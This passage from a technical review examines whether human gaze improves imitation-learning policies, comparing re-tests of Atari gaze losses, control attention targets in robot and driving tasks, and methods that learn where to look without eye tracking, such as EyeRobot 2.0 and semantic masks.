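The data and policies differed in many other ways. For example, the game paused for players in Atari-HEAD, and the later games used sticky actions. The original policies received a single frame, while in the re-test the researchers tuned the number of frames for each method, along with the learning rate and the weight of the gaze loss. They also averaged results over eight training runs, which makes a lucky result less likely.

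Tuning may have left the CGL loss with little influence. In Assault, Demon Attack, Enduro and Freeway, CGL's average scores were within 0.2% of BC's, closer than one would expect if the loss substantially changed the policy. Larger weights may have hurt performance on these recordings, or the search may not have covered the weights that work. Because of these differences, the re-test is not a direct replication and does not refute the original result, but it does show that CGL's large gains depend on conditions nobody has yet identified.

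The two tests with the printed action also disagree. In the original test by Saran, Zhang and colleagues, CGL scored higher than BC in 16 of 20 games. But plain BC scored 21% higher with the printed action in Centipede and 15% higher in Name This Game, so the printed action did not always cause confusion. In the re-test, the printed action lowered BC's score in every game, yet CGL improved on BC by only 0.8%.

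#### Driving, and smaller amounts of gaze

Banayeeanzade and colleagues left OREO out of GABRIL's driving experiment because it trained too slowly. Random masking could have produced a similar gain in driving too.

GABRIL still worked in Seaquest and Demon Attack with only a fifth of the gaze data, which is also consistent with gaze helping through feature selection. If gaze helped by revealing what the player intended at particular moments, discarding it for most of those moments should have hurt performance a lot. Learning a general rule, such as to watch the submarine and nearby enemies, takes far fewer examples. However, GABRIL's gains over BC were largest in these two games (33% and 53%), so a fifth of the data might not be enough where gaze has a weaker effect.

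### Other targets for the attention loss

An attention loss might help a robot policy just by keeping its attention steady, wherever the loss directs it. Pani and colleagues tested this on six of their GazeAct tasks by replacing the operators' gaze with other targets. They tried a uniform target, which weights every image patch equally; a central target, which puts most of the weight in the middle; and targets from an existing estimator that predicts where a person would look.

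| Target of the attention loss | Average success rate | Tasks with a higher rate than without the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | – |
| Uniform | 49.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Estimated gaze | 67.2% | 6 of 6 |
| Recorded operator gaze | 73.5% | 6 of 6 |

A loss that pulled attention towards uninformative places made the policy worse, so generic regularisation does not explain GazeAct's gain. This agrees with the AEGIS driving experiment, in which random maps did not improve reinforcement learning. The uniform target is a rather harsh control, though, because it forces the policy to attend to empty parts of the table. Pani and colleagues also do not report tuning the loss weight separately for each target, which matters because any target would do about as well as none if its weight were small enough.

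The estimated targets produced 7.7 of the 14 points of improvement, which suggests that over half of the gain did not require the gaze of the people who demonstrated these tasks. It probably still depended on gaze from other people doing other things. Pani and colleagues call the estimator a saliency model, but the work they cite for it concerns gaze estimation in first-person video, and such models normally learn from eye-tracking recordings.

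The operators' own gaze was better in all six tasks, by 4 to 10 points. With 100 rollouts per task, chance variation between rollouts is unlikely to explain the average difference, although another training run might change it. The operators may have looked at things that only they had a reason to look at. A simpler explanation is that the estimator was trained on a different kind of video and often missed the button or handle. A predictor trained on gaze from GazeAct's own operators could help separate these explanations, because it would suit the robot's images but still have no information about an individual operator beyond what those images show.

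### Other marks on the image

Zhou and colleagues mark the predicted gaze point with a crosshair in their robot policy's images. Any mark might help, for example by making the training images more varied, so they tried several kinds in the ball-catching task. They trained a separate policy for each kind and tested each one in 50 rollouts.

| Position of the crosshair | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
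|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Ball's extrapolated position 0.54 seconds later | 38% | 25.9–51.8% |
| Ball's current position | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
| Random | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| No crosshair | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |

A random crosshair did not help, so the mark has to be in an informative place. Marking the ball did not help either, even though the program put the mark on the ball in 94.5% of the 200 frames that the researchers checked by hand. Finding the ball was therefore not the policy's main difficulty, and this task doesn't fit the usual account of feature selection, in which gaze points out the relevant object.

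The policy needed an indication of where the ball was going. It acts on images from a single moment, which do not show the ball's speed or direction. The gaze predictor uses three frames and the extrapolation program tracks the ball over time, so both crosshairs add information about movement. Zhou and colleagues did not test a policy that receives the earlier frames directly. Such a policy might benefit much less from the crosshairs.

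The intervals for predicted gaze and extrapolation overlap, and the difference of seven catches in 50 could easily be chance. Still, there is some reason to think people do more than extrapolate. The researchers' extrapolation of the ball's path was off by an average of 420 pixels in a 2,160-pixel image when it started from the moment the operators' gaze settled near the meeting point, compared with 118 pixels when it started from the onset of the arm movement. The operators had also watched many balls roll down the same slope, and they could choose where along the path to catch each one. Their gaze may therefore reflect a plan, though any such plan served a goal that all the demonstrators shared.

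A weaker test removed the crosshair from the trained bowl-stacking policy's input, which cut its success rate from 72% to 58%. The policy had always seen a crosshair during training, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of gaze information.

### Shuffled gaze

Uniform, central and random maps differ from human gaze in shape as well as meaning. A stricter control would attach real gaze maps to the wrong frames. These shuffled maps have the same width and the same bias towards the screen's centre as the originals, and they cover the same regions equally often. They lack only the connection to what was happening when the person looked. This control is missing for both GazeAct's targets and Zhou and colleagues' crosshairs.

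The most closely matched controls are the fixed average mask in the CARLA experiment and the fixed central blob used by Chen and colleagues. Both reflected where drivers usually look, regardless of the current scene, and both performed worse than maps that changed with the scene. In driving, at least, part of the benefit depends on matching gaze to the current image.

Swapping gaze between people would address the question about rewards more directly. Suppose two operators clear the same table, and one has a private reason to be careful with the glasses. A researcher could exchange their gaze recordings at matching steps, so that each gaze map still marks sensible objects but comes from the wrong person. If a learner trained on the exchanged recordings infers the operators' priorities equally well, it has learned only what people in general look at, whereas a worse result would mean the original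 gaze contained information about the individual. The operators would need to behave almost identically, since their actions could otherwise reveal their different priorities.

### Attention learned without eye tracking

If gaze mainly shows a network where to look, a program might be able to learn where to look from the demonstrations alone. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) built a mechanical eyeball for *Eye, Robot*, using a camera that turns on a motorised mount beside a robot arm. They recorded human demonstrations with a 360-degree camera so that they could later reconstruct what the eyeball would have seen in any direction.

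Two networks then learn together. The first clones the arm movements from the eyeball's view, and the second controls the eyeball. The second network receives a higher reward when the first predicts an arm movement closer to the one in the demonstration. If looking at a towel makes the next movement easier to predict than looking at the wall, the second network learns to look at the towel. It also learned, without any recordings of human gaze, to search for a towel outside its view and to turn towards the bucket once the arm had grasped the towel.

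The test results compare cameras rather than sources of gaze. In one task, the robot had to put an eraser on a shelf that the researchers moved during the attempt. It succeeded every time with the eyeball, in 10% of attempts with a wrist camera, and in 40% with a wrist camera and an external one. When the robot had to pick up and place the eraser without this disturbance, it succeeded every time with the wrist camera and in 60% of attempts with the eyeball.

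Its 2026 successor, *EyeRobot 2.0*, provides a closer comparison. It uses a fixed stereo camera and simulates eye movements by warping the images to centre on a chosen point. A network chooses which object to look at from a short list for each task, and is again rewarded for the accuracy of the cloned movements. A baseline policy received the same stereo images without gaze.

Over seven real tasks, the average success rate was 66.5% with learned gaze and about 27% without it. Capping a marker and putting it in a bag succeeded in 68% of attempts with gaze and 4% without. In three tasks with colourful distracting objects on the table, the policy with gaze made its first grasp in 56 of 75 attempts, and the policy without gaze in 12. The policy with gaze completed the whole task in only 17 of those attempts, and the policy without gaze never did.

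EyeRobot 2.0's gains come partly from better vision and partly from expressing the gripper's movements relative to the point the robot is looking at, as GazeBot does. In simulation, switching to ordinary coordinates erased the advantage of about 20 points. Removing the extra detail around the gaze point reduced the average in the real tasks from 66.5% to 46.5% but made no difference in simulation.

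Like a predicted gaze map, this kind of gaze cannot add information about the demonstrator's reward, because the program computes it from the recorded images and actions and from object labels that don't depend on the individual. The large gains therefore show how much a robot can benefit from looking in the right place, even when it learns nothing new about the goal. The experiments don't include human gaze, so they cannot show whether recorded eye movements would have worked even better.

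#### Semantic masks in driving

Driving simulators offer another substitute for gaze, because they record which object each pixel belongs to. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used these labels to make masks of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges. It then trained a driving policy with a KL loss that pulled the policy's attention towards the masked areas, much as GazeAct does with gaze. An automated driver supplied the demonstrations, so the experiment involved no human goals.

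With 14 hours of driving data, the share of routes completed in an unfamiliar town rose from 41% to 79%, and with four hours it rose from 16% to 65%. The researchers also distorted the masks to imitate the errors of a real object-recognition system, and a policy trained on the distorted masks still completed 71% of routes.

With 55 hours of data from six towns, the attention loss raised the completion rate only from 70% to 73%. A small gain is expected if the loss helps with feature selection, because a network with enough examples can find the relevant objects by itself. But the loss also raised the driving score, which accounts for collisions and ignored traffic lights as well as completion, from 36 to 58. The researchers used different test routes for the two datasets, so comparing the results does not isolate the effect of more data.

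Porres and colleagues also tried giving the policy predicted masks as input while it drove. Multiplying the image by the mask raised the completion rate to 66%, but adding the mask as an extra image channel left it at 42%, almost the same as without masks. ViSaRL also adds its gaze map as an extra channel, and it did worst in the Atari re-test. Some disappointing results with gaze may therefore be due more to how the network receives the map than to the map's content.

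These masks and the hand-written list that Biswas and colleagues used to generate synthetic gaze both contain a person's judgement about which kinds of object matter on a road. Such a judgement takes a few minutes to write down. A list for folding a towel is harder to write because the relevant edge keeps changing, so eye tracking could help more there. But Zhou and colleagues' crosshair barely improved towel folding.

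#### Attention learned from reward

In reinforcement learning, total reward provides another signal for where to look. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) reason in *Gaze on the Prize* that if two similar images lead to very different total rewards, the details that distinguish them probably matter. For example, a gripper might be directly above a cube in one image and slightly to its left in another, and only the first attempt succeeds. The program adjusts a single oval region of attention until the two images look clearly different within it, which draws the region towards the gripper and the cube.

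On simulated robot tasks, this made learning up to 2.52 times as sample-efficient. The method needs rewards that vary between attempts, which uniformly successful demonstrations do not provide. It uses a known reward to find out where to look, the reverse of gaze-based reward learning. Human gaze is most useful as a substitute when the reward is unknown.

### Comparing human and machine attention

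A comparison on six Atari games by Saran, Zhang and colleagues suggests that programs trained only on the score can end up attending to some of the same things as people. If score and gaze lead to similar attention, gaze may largely be a shortcut to features that a program could otherwise find with much more practice.

The size of the match is hard to interpret because KL divergence depends strongly on how widely a program spreads its attention. The Ms. Pac-Man program's divergence from human gaze in the other five games was 3.1 to 3.8, whereas the Phoenix program's was 9.9 to 14.6. The Phoenix program probably concentrated on a few places, which greatly increases the divergence when people look elsewhere. In one Breakout image, the program attended to more of the screen than the predicted human gaze covered, and the measure is designed to leave out most of that excess. The images also came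 from the programs' own games, which may include situations that the human players rarely met.

EyeRobot 2.0 allows a rough comparison of when people and machines look at things. In simulation, every policy looked first at the object it was about to grasp, as people do. In three tasks, the policy then looked at the second object. While the robot put a lid on a pot or hung up a spoon, its gaze stayed on the lid or the spoon. The people who cleared a table for GAZEMANI, by contrast, usually looked at the destination before letting go.
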